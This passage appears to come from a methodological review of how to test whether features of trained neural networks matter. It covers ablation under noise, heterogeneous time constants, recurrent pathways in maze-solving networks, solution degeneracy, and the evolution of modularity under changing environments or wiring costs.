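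If the patterns do not overlap (β = 0), α disappears from the formula for accuracy, so irrelevant information uses energy but causes no extra errors at any noise level. With some overlap it does reduce accuracy, but the reduction does not grow steadily with noise. With γ = α = 1 and β = 0.5, removing the irrelevant response raises accuracy by almost nothing at σ = 0.1, by 1.6 percentage points at σ = 0.5 and by 0.5 points at σ = 1. The gain is small at low noise because almost all the answers are already right, and at high noise because the noise itself causes most of the errors.

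Stroud and colleagues found very little overlap in the networks they trained with medium noise and medium cost. In those networks, weaker width coding probably saved energy more than it improved accuracy. The model therefore provides good support for the claim that discarding irrelevant information helps under an activity cost, but much less for the claim that it makes a noisy network more accurate.

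Width coding in the networks trained with low noise and a small firing penalty looks like a remnant of their random initial weights. In the model, the best value of α is zero at every setting, but near that optimum the pressure towards zero is proportional to the firing penalty λ, so training with a small penalty hardly removes the width information. Consistent with this, width stayed close to undecodable throughout training when Stroud and colleagues first set the input weights to zero, and highly decodable throughout when they started with large random weights.

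Relevant coding illustrates a different problem. The model gives its best strength as

γ* = 2σ · √W(1/(8πλ²σ⁴))

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. With λ = 1, this works out at 0.42 for σ = 0.1, 0.70 for σ = 0.35 and 0.39 for σ = 1. At first the response has to grow to stay distinguishable from the noise, but beyond σ ≈ 0.35 the extra energy is no longer worth it. A researcher who sampled only low noise would find that relevant coding rises with noise, one who sampled only high noise would find that it falls, and one who compared 0.1 with 1 would find almost no change. Yet without relevant coding, the model can only guess at any noise level.

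Stroud and colleagues proposed a mechanism for early colour in which negative colour inputs push neurons below the firing threshold, where they incur no activity penalty, and the later shape input combines with this hidden activity to produce the answer. In two-neuron networks, they could plot the whole process and see firing drop to zero during the colour period. In the 50-neuron networks, the evidence was a correlation of −0.9 between the share of negative colour inputs and how well a decoder could recover early colour.

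### What the reviewers questioned about the brain

Stroud and colleagues compared their networks with recordings of 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. As the monkeys learned the task, early colour and width became harder to decode, and the combination of colour and shape that predicted reward became easier. Networks with medium noise and medium activity cost changed in the same way. Stroud and colleagues concluded that the cortex comes to represent as little irrelevant information as possible.

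The journal *eLife* published the reviews of Stroud and colleagues' paper, and its editors called the evidence that the same mechanisms operate in the cortex "incomplete". One reviewer described the match between the networks and the monkeys as highly qualitative, because they differed in timing, activity levels and decoding accuracy, and only the changes over learning were comparable. Another argued that the data did not support an explanation based on metabolic cost, because the change in colour coding could have other causes. A third pointed out that the irrelevant information might be suppressed before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

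In their reply, Stroud and colleagues called the criticism about metabolic cost unnecessarily strong. They noted that firing rates in the monkeys had fallen over learning, as expected if activity has a metabolic cost, but accepted that suppression might already occur in the inputs. The fall in firing makes their explanation more plausible, but it is another correlation, and many kinds of learning could produce it. Stroud and colleagues also agreed with the first reviewer's more general point that information a decoder can recover from a circuit may be highly relevant to the task or entirely irrelevant to it.

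### Shared and varied time constants

Neurons in the brain have widely different time constants, and researchers have asked whether this variety is useful or just the result of untidy development. Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, tested this in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. They gave each network either one shared time constant or a random spread, then either fixed these values or trained them along with the weights. Keeping a single value throughout amounts to removing the variety before training.

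The five tasks differed in how much the timing of the input mattered. N-MNIST consists of handwritten digits recorded by a moving sensor, and F-MNIST consists of still pictures of clothing converted into pulses. DVS128 contains hand gestures, SHD spoken digits and SSC spoken commands. The table gives the percent accuracy on new examples.

| Starting time constants | Adjusted in training? | N-MNIST | F-MNIST | DVS128 | SHD | SSC |
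|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | No | 97.4 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Varied | No | 97.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Shared | Yes | 96.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Varied | Yes | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |

A comparison of the first and last rows shows that variety in time constants added about 10 points on each of the speech tasks, 5 on gestures and nothing on handwritten digits. The feature-by-condition interaction between digits and speech is therefore about 10 points. A badly chosen shared time constant could have produced a similar gap, so for SHD Perez-Nieves and colleagues searched for the best one and used it in the comparison.

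F-MNIST fits the pattern less well. It has little temporal structure, yet starting with varied time constants raised accuracy by almost 8 points, while adjusting them in training gave no improvement. The uncertainty in accuracy was 7.4 points when the time constants started at a shared value, compared with 0.1 when they started at varied values. Variety seems to have made learning more reliable here, an effect that a test on finished networks could easily miss.

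After training, the time constants formed a broad distribution on every task, close to a log-normal or gamma curve, and the distribution was similar whether the networks had started with shared or varied values. Perez-Nieves and colleagues took this consistency as a sign that the learned distributions may be optimal. But the distribution was also broad on N-MNIST, where networks with one fixed time constant did just as well, so a broad distribution alone doesn't show that varied time constants improve performance. Accuracy on N-MNIST was near its ceiling, though, so a small benefit may have gone unnoticed.

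The benefit of varied time constants also depended on the test. Perez-Nieves and colleagues sped up and slowed down the spoken digits. At a time scale of about 4, outside the training range, networks with varied time constants reached 47% accuracy, about 7 points more than networks with a shared one. Varying the initial time constants was enough for this gain; training them raised peak accuracy but did not help the networks generalise further. The researchers also tuned networks for one speed, then trained and tested them at another. A wide spread of time constants kept accuracy high at every speed but lowered it slightly at the tuned speed.

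Networks can also perform well without varied time constants. Perez-Nieves and colleagues reached 82.7% on SHD with 128 neurons, and they cite an earlier network that reached 83.2% with 1,024 neurons and a shared time constant, helped by additional altered training examples. In Perez-Nieves and colleagues' model, varying the firing threshold or reset value made no appreciable difference, because this does little more than rescale the neuron's activity. *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning* argues that studying one kind of variety at a time gives an incomplete picture.

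### Memory demand and the order of training

The correlation between time constants and a condition can change direction depending on how researchers train the networks. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues gave networks of 500 units a stream of zeros and ones and controlled the memory demand with a number N. In one task, *N-parity*, the network had to report whether the last N digits contained an odd number of ones. In the other, it had to report whether the current digit matched the one N − 1 steps earlier.

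Networks struggled to learn either task beyond about N = 10 without a gradual increase in N, so the researchers started at N = 2 and raised N by one whenever accuracy reached 98%. Under the *single-head* curriculum, the network had one output and had to solve only the newest N. Under the *multi-head* curriculum, it gained a new output for each N and had to keep solving all the earlier ones. Multi-head networks reliably reached N = 100 or more on both tasks, even though their curriculum sounds harder, while single-head networks reached about 35 on parity and 90 on matching.

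In single-head networks, the average time constant and its spread both grew with N. In multi-head networks, the average fell towards 1, the value at which a unit has no memory of its own. Their overall activity still slowed with N about as much as in single-head networks, because signals circulated through the connections. Averaging the time constants of the two groups would obscure both trends, and a researcher who tried only the single-head curriculum would wrongly conclude that long memory requires slow units.

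Khajehabdollahi and colleagues then gave every unit the same fixed time constant of 1, 2 or 3 and trained only the weights. Single-head networks performed significantly worse at all three values than with trained time constants. Multi-head networks did as well with a fixed value of 1 as with trained values, but much worse at 2 or 3. The learned averages therefore correctly indicated the direction of the effect under both curricula. For single-head networks, though, the test does not separate the benefit of varied units from that of slow ones, because it included no shared value above 3 and a fixed value cannot grow as N rises. Perez-Nieves and colleagues separated the two better by searching for the best shared value.

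An ablation experiment agreed with the shared-value test. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues removed either the 20 slowest or the 20 fastest units, 4% of the network, and measured

relative accuracy = (accuracy after ablation − 0.5) / (intact accuracy − 0.5)

This scale runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (no damage), which makes networks with different intact scores easier to compare. For small N, ablating individual units reduced performance by less than 1% under either curriculum. At N = 30, removing the slowest units did much more damage than removing the fastest in single-head networks, whereas removing the fastest did more damage in multi-head networks. The effect of removing slow units therefore depends on memory demand, but only under the single-head curriculum. The comparison between curricula is somewhat uneven, because the 20 slowest units in single-head networks had time constants 2.7 times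 as long as those in multi-head networks.

Other features changed along with the time constants. In single-head networks, the average connection became more strongly negative as N grew. This could suggest that inhibition stores memories, but Khajehabdollahi and colleagues suspected that it keeps slow units from exciting one another out of control, so they weakened the negative connections by up to 10%. Activity exploded in single-head networks but stayed within a reasonable range in multi-head networks. Inhibition is therefore important in single-head networks, apparently because their units are slow, and a multi-head network can meet the same memory demand without the extra inhibition.

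Multi-head networks also tolerated random changes to their connections better than single-head networks, although they rely on those connections for their memory. A network can depend entirely on a feature and still tolerate small changes to it, so how well it tolerates them is a poor measure of how much it depends on the feature.

Seemingly minor training details can also affect which mechanism appears. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports on more than 35,000 trained recurrent networks that held short-term memories either in states that change very slowly or in repeating cycles of activity. The learning rate and the length of the delay affected which mechanism emerged, and adding a short period after the response could change which was more common. A correlation between a memory mechanism and task difficulty may therefore hold for one version of a task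 but not for a nearly identical one.

### Time constants for every synapse

A synapse is the connection between two neurons, and its effect on the receiving neuron can also fade quickly or slowly. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HetSyn*, gave every synapse in a spiking network its own time constant. The current from synapse i is

Iᵢ(t) = ρᵢ · Iᵢ(t−1) + wᵢ · zᵢ(t), where ρᵢ = exp(−Δt/τᵢ)

Here zᵢ(t) is 1 when a pulse arrives and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the strength of the synapse, and ρᵢ is the share of the current that remains after a time step of length Δt. The neuron adds up these currents and subtracts a reset current after it fires. If all the values of ρ are equal, the result is an ordinary network with one shared time constant. If they are equal within each neuron but differ between neurons, the result is the kind of network Perez-Nieves and colleagues studied. Deng and colleagues could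 therefore compare these two versions, the general one, and a fourth with adaptive firing thresholds in one framework.

One task was to reproduce a target signal from repeated bursts of input with silent gaps between them. Networks with a separate time constant for each synapse learned fastest and had the lowest error, with or without noise added to the input. Networks with a shared time constant produced almost no output during the gaps, which Deng and colleagues attribute to time constants too short to span them. If so, these networks may have lacked slow synapses rather than varied ones, and a single, longer time constant might have reduced their disadvantage. The versions also differ in how many parameters training can adjust. Giving each neuron its own time constant added only 0.23% to the parameter count of Perez-Nieves and colleagues' SHD networks, whereas giving each synapse its own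 roughly doubles the count.

Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the importance of variety directly, on a task that required comparing two cues 800 milliseconds apart. They "masked" a growing share of the synaptic time constants, which meant that training could not change them, and accuracy was 100% even with 80% masked. They present this as evidence that varied time constants are critical for memory, but the masked synapses kept their existing time constants. If those values differed from one another, most of the variety was still present. The experiment shows that a network can solve this task with only a fifth of its time constants trained. To measure the importance of variety, the researchers would have had to set the masked values equal.

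### Rule-coding units with little effect on behaviour

A feature can look even more useful when its meaning is obvious. In *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2022) trained an artificial agent on a task in which a rule determines how to respond to a pair of stimuli. The agent combined a recurrent network with an associative memory, from which it could retrieve past information. After training, some units in the recurrent network responded to the abstract rule itself, much like some neurons in the brain.

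Ablating these rule-coding units had minimal effect on performance, while ablating other units in the same recurrent network could severely degrade it. Neuroscientists often lesion a whole region because they cannot target a particular set of neurons. If they found rule-coding units in this network and then lesioned all of it, performance would collapse because the lesion also removed the other units, and they would wrongly take this as confirmation that the rule-coding units guide behaviour.

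AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the rule representations as epiphenomenal, meaning that they are by-products. The representations may instead be redundant, and ablating these units after training does not show whether they helped the agent learn the task.

### Networks that perform best with noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that recurrent networks trained with noise often perform worse when the noise is removed. Tests of importance under noise usually assume that removing it does not hurt performance. They trained networks to compute simple functions, steer through a maze, keep track of a position and perform six tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Networks trained with noise added to each unit's input, before the activation function, often performed best at a noise level close to the one used in training. Function-computing networks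 trained with noise added after the activation function performed best with no noise.

This happens because f responds differently to positive and negative noise. Suppose a unit outputs zero for any negative input and its average input is zero. Without noise, it outputs zero. With noise of standard deviation 1, only the positive half gets through, so its average output is about 0.4. During training, the other weights adjust to this extra activity, so removing it along with the noise shifts the network's answers. Eckstein and Srinivasan confirmed that most of the added error was a consistent bias. Without noise, the answers varied less from trial to trial but were wrong on average. Networks trained with very little noise did not show the effect.

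This complicates the earlier suggestion to test each network at both low and high noise. A network trained at high noise may do badly at low noise because the noise is missing, so its score would be too low even before the ablation. Switching the noise off to get cleaner measurements has the same drawback. In the networks of Stroud and colleagues, noise also passes through a threshold before it reaches other neurons, so removing it after training could bias their outputs too. Researchers can check for this by measuring the intact network over a range of noise levels before ablating anything.

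Noise can appear important or harmful depending on when researchers remove it. In the function-computing networks, switching it off after training increased the error. But the networks Eckstein and Srinivasan trained with less noise performed better, even when each network was compared at its best noise level.

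## Connection pathways in networks trained on mazes

The multi-head networks showed that a recurrent network can remember without slow units, through connections that carry activity from one time step to the next. Ghosh and Goodman's seven optional pathways include every place such a connection could go in a network with three groups of units. They trained networks with every combination of pathways, so one can effectively remove a pathway before training by comparing networks trained with and without it. They also used aggregate features of the trained networks to predict performance, so removal and prediction can be compared on the same networks.

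### Seven optional pathways

The simplest network in this family has input units, hidden units and output units, and signals only move forward. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, write it as

y = g(W_ho · f(W_ih · x))

Here x is the list of inputs, y is the list of outputs, and f and g are activation functions. W_ih is a *weight matrix*, a table of the strengths of all the connections from input to hidden units, and W_ho is the same for hidden to output units. The output depends only on the current input, so the network has no memory. A standard recurrent network adds a third matrix, W_hh, which feeds the hidden units' previous activity back into them, as in the update rule given earlier. Three groups of units allow nine such matrices:

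| From | To input | To hidden | To output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | W_ii, optional | W_ih, always present | W_io, optional |
| Hidden | W_hi, optional | W_hh, optional | W_ho, always present |
| Output | W_oi, optional | W_oh, optional | W_oo, optional |

The network is purely feedforward with none of the seven optional pathways and fully connected with all seven. Ghosh and Goodman call the 126 architectures in between *partially recurrent neural networks*, although one of them adds only the shortcut W_io and so has no recurrence.

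Each network controlled an agent in a grid maze. At every step, the agent's sensors provided clues about the shortest route, and the network either paused the agent or moved it in one of four directions. The task required some memory. The researchers often added separate random noise to each sensor at each step. They trained the networks with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring.

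Ghosh and Goodman scored networks on fitness, learning speed and robustness. Fitness ran from 0, for ending at the point furthest from the goal, to 1, for taking the shortest path. Learning speed ran from 0, for never learning the task, to 100, for learning it as fast as possible. For robustness, they tested each trained network at increasing levels of sensor noise and took the area under its fitness curve. Two networks can have the same area but differ in fitness at particular noise levels. For example, a network whose fitness falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same area as one that stays at 0.7, although the first is better at low noise and the second at high noise.

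### How much one pathway matters

The fully connected architecture had a median fitness of 0.93 across its 50 networks. Only the purely feedforward architecture (0.48) and the one that added just the shortcut W_io (0.49) consistently failed to learn the task well. The other 125 scored between 0.91 and 0.93, some with only a quarter as many parameters as the fully connected network. Ghosh and Goodman also trained feedforward networks with as many parameters as the fully connected ones. These reached only 0.56, so having too few parameters was not the main reason the feedforward networks failed.

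The two failing architectures are the only ones that lack all six optional pathways other than W_io. Any one of those six is therefore enough to give the network the memory it needs, so the importance of each depends heavily on the others.

Adding W_hh, the connections among hidden units, to the purely feedforward architecture raises median fitness from 0.48 to at least 0.91, but removing it from the fully connected architecture lowers fitness by at most 0.02. Among the 64 pairs of architectures that differ only in W_hh, it makes a large difference in just two, where none of the other five memory pathways is present. The average difference over all 64 pairs is at most about 0.03. A network with no other source of memory cannot do the task without W_hh, but a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that W_hh hardly matters.

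Adding W_oo, the connections among output units, to the feedforward architecture raises fitness by about 0.44, as adding W_hh does. Adding both also raises it by about 0.44, rather than 0.88, so their interaction is about −0.44 and they are redundant on this task. A trained network might still rely on one of them, so ablating it after training could reduce fitness far more than leaving it out from the start.

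The other two scores separated the architectures better. Compared with the fully connected architecture, 19 architectures learned significantly faster and nine were significantly more robust to noise. Each of these lacks at least one pathway, so leaving out connections improved them. Most architectures lack several pathways, however, so comparing them with the fully connected one can't show which omission helped.

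Comparing pairs of networks that differ in one pathway solves this problem. Ghosh and Goodman did this across several maze tasks in their full study, *Partial recurrence enables robust and efficient computation*. *How does the structure of a neural circuit shape its function?* (2025), a thread that accompanied the study, explains that they made the tasks more complex by removing cues or walls. Connections among hidden units slowed learning in one task and sped it up in another. The shortcut from input to output sped up learning in only some tasks and architectures. The published version has a more cautious title, *Partial recurrence can enable robust and efficient computation*, which fits these results better.

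Image networks show the same dependence on conditions. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* compares pairs of networks on images made harder to recognise by increasing debris, random noise or clutter. Recurrent networks lost less accuracy than feedforward ones as debris or noise increased. Lateral connections, which run within a layer, helped more with debris, while top-down connections, which run back to an earlier layer, helped more with noise. Recurrent networks also made fewer errors than feedforward ones in clutter, but the errors of most of them rose by similar amounts as clutter increased. Recurrence therefore helped about equally at each level of clutter, so its feature-by-condition interaction was close to zero.

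Even "feedback" may be too broad a feature, because counting feedback connections would miss the effect of their length. In *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain*, researchers varied how many layers a feedback connection spanned while keeping the layer where it ended the same. To measure how much the feedback helped at each noise level, they compared the networks' performance on noisy images at the first and last of 15 time steps. In the longer of two networks, medium-range feedback gave the greatest average robustness.

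Single units can also matter more under one condition than another. Ghosh and Butler describe a 2024 paper, *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, that used ablation to compare two kinds of neuron. Additive neurons respond to sight and sound together about as strongly as the sum of their responses to each, while supra-additive neurons respond more strongly than that. Additive neurons were relatively more important when signals were dense, and supra-additive neurons when signals were sparse.

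### Input sensitivity and memory

To explain why the maze architectures performed differently, Ghosh and Goodman measured how strongly each network's outputs responded to its current and earlier inputs:

S(t, k) = ‖∂O_t / ∂I_(t+k)‖_F, with k ≤ 0

O_t is the set of outputs at step t, and I_(t+k) is the set of inputs at the same step (k = 0) or an earlier one (k < 0). The fraction stands for a table of derivatives, which give the change in each output for a small change in each input. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, turns the table into one number by squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the square root. The two aggregate features are averages, marked by angle brackets:

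input sensitivity: S = ⟨S(t, 0)⟩

memory at lag k: M_k = ⟨S(t, k) / S(t, 0)⟩

For example, suppose a network has one unit, which doubles the current input and adds half of its own previous activity. Its sensitivity is 2 to the current input and 1 to the previous input. Its memory is therefore 0.5 one step back and 0.25 two steps back. A feedforward network has a memory of 0 at every earlier step, no matter how sensitive it is to the current input.

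Ghosh and Goodman calculated these features from 1,000 test trials per network. The architecture that learned fastest gave more weight to current inputs, whereas the most robust one relied more on past inputs. Averaging over past inputs can reduce noise, but old readings can be out of date because the agent moves. Ghosh and Goodman describe the robust architecture's strategy as positive feedback and note that it works in this set of mazes. Relying less on past inputs might work better in a maze where the right direction changed more often.

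They then trained random forests to predict each network's fitness, learning speed and robustness from either its sensitivity or its memory. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. All the forests predicted significantly better than chance, so both features carry information about how well a network functions. The amount of information could still be small, because even a weak relation can be significant across thousands of networks.

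The 100 networks without recurrence have zero memory and a fitness of about 0.5, while the other architectures have a median fitness above 0.9. A forest could therefore also beat chance at predicting fitness by separating these two groups with a single split, even if it predicted nothing about the differences among the other 6,300 networks.

Even if memory predicts robustness, it may not cause it, since the wiring could also cause both. It would help to check whether memory predicts robustness among the 50 networks of a single architecture, because they all have the same pathways. A stronger test would change memory while keeping the wiring fixed, perhaps by adding a memory term to the training objective, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selectivity.

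In the paired comparisons, the experimenters chose which pathways to include, so a consistent difference in performance between two architectures must come from the added pathway. But adding a pathway changes the network's memory, its number of parameters and possibly how easily it trains, and the comparison does not show which of these changes affected performance.

### Equally good networks that differ inside

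Ghosh and Goodman trained 50 networks of each architecture because networks with the same wiring can turn out differently. *Solution degeneracy* means that networks trained on the same task reach similar performance in different ways. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured it in 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks: remembering binary values, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from movements. They stopped training each network shortly after its error fell below a threshold for the task, so that the networks they compared had similar final errors.

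They measured the differences at three levels. For weights, they used

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖_F

W₁ and W₂ are the recurrent weight matrices of two networks, and P reorders the units of the second. Without this reordering, two networks that differ only in how their units are numbered would look different, since unit 5 in one may have the same function as unit 80 in the other.

For dynamics, the way activity changes over time, Huang and colleagues fitted each network with a linear rule, A, that predicts its next state from its recent activity. They then measured

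d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C · A₂ · C⁻¹‖_F

where C can rotate or reflect the second network's activity to match the first as closely as possible. Finally, for behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or just the delay in the pulse task, and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. Networks that all do well on familiar trials may fail differently on longer ones.

The networks' dynamics became more similar but their weights became more different when the researchers made tasks harder, either by adding input and output channels or by lengthening the delay in the pulse task. Behaviour on longer trials also became more consistent. Larger networks and structural regularization, which constrains the connections during training, reduced the differences in dynamics, weights and behaviour.

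Networks with nearly the same activity may therefore differ widely in an aggregate feature calculated from their weights, as modularity often is. The spread of a feature across networks can also change with the operating condition. If harder tasks allow fewer kinds of dynamics, the feature's average may shift because some solutions no longer appear, rather than because each network has changed gradually.

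Suppose, as an invented example, that networks can hold a memory either in slow units or by passing signals around a loop, and that both methods work equally well at every noise level. A measure of slow activity is 0.8 in networks that use slow units and 0.2 in networks that use loops. At low noise, half the networks use each method, so the average is 0.5. At high noise, 70% use slow units, so the average rises to 0.62. No network scores 0.5 or 0.62, and slow units are no more useful than loops at high noise. The average reflects what training tends to produce, and the two solutions can be seen only in the individual values.

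Ghosh and Goodman summarised memory for each architecture with medians and quartiles, which can also conceal separate groups. Ghosh and Butler recommend reporting how often a model reproduces a behaviour and under what conditions, since even a different random seed can produce a different solution. To claim that a feature is important, researchers would also need to ablate it in networks from each group, because an average across groups could combine a large loss in performance in one with no loss in another.

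A feature shared by every network may not be necessary, even on a hard task with few solutions, because networks can also resemble one another when researchers build them in the same way. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) concludes that seemingly minor differences in architecture strongly influence which solution a network learns. The researchers compared six architectures, combining three activation functions with the presence or absence of Dale's law, a rule that makes each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory, and trained 100 networks of each type to similar performance. A feature found in all 100 networks of one type might be absent from another type that performs just as well, so agreement among networks is stronger evidence that a feature is necessary when their designs differ.

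### Predicting ability from wiring

Another approach is to measure the wiring before training and ask how much a network could learn with it. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) did this for all 4,096 possible patterns of connections among four neurons, excluding connections from a neuron to itself. They trained each one on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits, which assign a 0 or 1 to each four-bit input. Each input determined the neurons' initial activity, the network ran for three steps, and an output neuron read out the result.

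Their main score, *Utility*, was the share of functions that a network learned to compute without any errors:

Utility = (number of functions computed perfectly) / 65,536

They trained each network from ten random starting points and counted a function as learned if any attempt succeeded. Utility therefore measures what a wiring pattern can learn, unlike Ghosh and Goodman's medians, which measure typical performance. Two patterns could have the same Utility even if one succeeded on every attempt and the other on only one in ten.

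Networks with more connections generally had higher Utility, but the number of connections alone was a poor predictor, and some sparse networks did better than denser ones. Short cycles accounted for much of the difference. In a 2-cycle, two neurons connect to each other, and in a 3-cycle, signals pass through three neurons and return to the first. Talpir and Schneidman trained a small neural network on half of the networks to predict Utility from these features, then tested it on the other half. The counts of connections, 2-cycles and 3-cycles captured most of the predictive power of the full wiring diagram.

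This is an impressive result, but prediction would have been easier if Talpir and Schneidman split all 4,096 patterns at random. Two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered have the same abilities and the same counts, so many test networks would have had a renumbered copy in the training half. The structural features are also related. Adding a cycle usually means adding connections, and it removes some *sinks*, neurons that send no signals to the others. Training could not have produced the cycles, because the researchers chose the wiring, but prediction alone cannot separate the effect of cycles from that of related features.

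Talpir and Schneidman also looked for the simplest wiring that could compute each function. They called a network a *Minimal Solver* for a function if no network made by removing some of its connections could learn it. Networks with short cycles were often Minimal Solvers for many functions, while some other networks with high Utility were Minimal Solvers for almost none. Removing connections from the second group before training had little effect because sparser networks could learn the same functions. This analysis comes closer to testing importance than the prediction does, because it compares networks with and without particular connections.

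For larger networks, the researchers changed the number of cycles directly. They used 10 input neurons and added interneurons, which receive no outside input but exchange signals with the rest of the network, for up to 100 neurons in total. The randomly connected networks contained many 3-cycles. Networks with the same density of connections but no cycles performed poorly. Their performance partly recovered when the researchers connected their input neurons widely to the interneurons, so part of the problem was that signals did not spread far enough.

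To test whether cycles help only by spreading signals, Talpir and Schneidman built networks without 3-cycles in which each input could reach as many neurons as possible within three steps. These networks did badly, which they took as evidence that cycles do more than spread signals, perhaps by providing short-term memory. But these networks often did worse than ordinary acyclic networks, which also have no 3-cycles, so something else about their wiring must have hurt them. That may account for some of their disadvantage against the random networks.

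Adding cycles provided better evidence. At the same connection density, random networks enriched with 3-cycles were significantly more accurate than ordinary random networks in nearly every comparison. The exceptions were networks with at least 80 neurons and at least 15% of the possible connections, which already contained many short cycles. Adding cycles helped sparse networks most, so testing only large, dense networks could have made cycles seem unimportant.

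## Modularity and size in networks shaped by their environment

Talpir and Schneidman chose the wiring of their networks in advance, but in simulated evolution the wiring can change too. Researchers test a population of networks on a task and make more copies of those that do best, while random mutations add, remove or alter connections in the copies. This lets them study how the environment affects the wiring. Much of the debate is about whether changing environments favour modular or large networks because these cope better with change.

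### Measuring modularity

The standard measure of modularity, *Q*, is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share that chance would put there:

Q = Σ_a [e_a/m − (d_a/2m)²]

Here m is the number of connections in the network, e_a is the number inside module a, and d_a is the sum of the connection counts of all units in module a.

Suppose six units form two triangles joined by one connection. The network has seven connections, three inside each triangle. In each triangle, two units have two connections and one has three, so d_a is 7. Q is therefore 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36. A second connection between the triangles would lower Q to 0.25, and a third would lower it to 0.17. With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5, which it reaches when nothing connects them.

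Researchers usually assign units to modules with an algorithm that searches for the assignment with the highest Q. The search can find a positive Q even in a random network, and Q also tends to increase with network size. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, therefore used a rescaled version:

Q_m = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

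Q_real is the network's own value, Q_rand is the average for random networks whose units have the same numbers of connections, and Q_max is the highest possible value. A network scores 0 if it is only as modular as the average random network.

### Goals that change in a modular way

The debate began when Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved networks towards goals that changed over time but always combined the same smaller problems. For example, a network might have to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina and report first whether both halves contain a pattern, and later whether either does. The networks evolved a module for each smaller problem, and when the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules.

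Under a constant goal, the networks usually became non-modular. Even those that started out modular soon gained connections that made them less modular but fitter. Modularity therefore seemed to be an advantage when goals changed in this way, but a disadvantage under a constant goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also helped explain why such goals can speed up evolution.

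Changing goals do not always produce modularity, however. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites that kept evolving in response to each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. The researchers suspected that this was because the whole target pattern changed at once, but modularity also failed to evolve when only half of the pattern mattered for the contest.

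Parter and colleagues looked for the effect in the *metabolic networks* of 117 species of living bacteria. A metabolic network shows which substances a cell can convert into which others. They sorted the species into six types of habitat, from the most constant (inside a host) to the most variable (soil). Modularity increased with habitat variability, with a correlation of 0.63. In variable habitats, the modules were also more likely to correspond to a single metabolic function, such as making amino acids.

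Network size complicates this result, because species from variable habitats also tended to have larger networks. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 substances, but it fell to 0.24 when they removed the effect of size statistically. After the statistical correction, habitat accounted for only about 6% of the variation in modularity that size left unexplained, compared with 40% of all the variation before it.

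The two controls give conflicting results, and each has a weakness. Parter and colleagues made the smaller networks by contracting pathways and trimming loose ends, so these networks may have kept traces of their original size. The statistical control may remove some of the habitat's own effect on modularity. If a variable habitat causes a species to keep more pathways, and these form separate modules, the network becomes more modular partly by growing. The ranking of habitats was also partly a matter of judgement, and only three of the 117 species lived in soil.

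*E. coli* moves between its host and the outside world, while its relative *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and always has to supply them with amino acids. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, and can use one without the other when either substance is available from outside. *Buchnera* has partly merged the two pathways. This supports the idea that constant needs allow modules to merge, although it is only one pair of species.

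Other researchers have questioned both the correlation and its interpretation, for example in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) asked whether modularity could be a by-product of natural selection that favours only the ability to survive in several chemical environments.

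### Modularity from a cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modularity can also evolve without any change in the environment. They evolved networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel retina contained a pattern of interest. In one treatment, they selected networks only for correct answers. In the other, they also selected for shorter wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Wiring length influenced selection only 25% of the time, so that correct answers would matter more. They ran each treatment 50 times for 25,000 generations.

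The median modularity (Q) was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. With the cost, the modules also often matched the two halves of the task. When Clune and colleagues split each network into its two best modules, the left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it.

Nothing in these experiments rewarded Q directly, so the modularity must have come from the connection cost and its interaction with the task. Clune and colleagues ran several further experiments to find out how:

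- They evolved networks on a task that does not divide into parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Networks with a connection cost were still more modular than those without one, although less modular than on the original task.
- They replaced the cost with a random number for each network, to check whether any second objective would have the same effect. It did not.
- They made mutations that removed connections ten times as likely as mutations that added them. The networks did not lose connections or become modular.
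- They measured randomly generated networks, which had not evolved to do anything. Those with cheaper wiring tended to be more modular.

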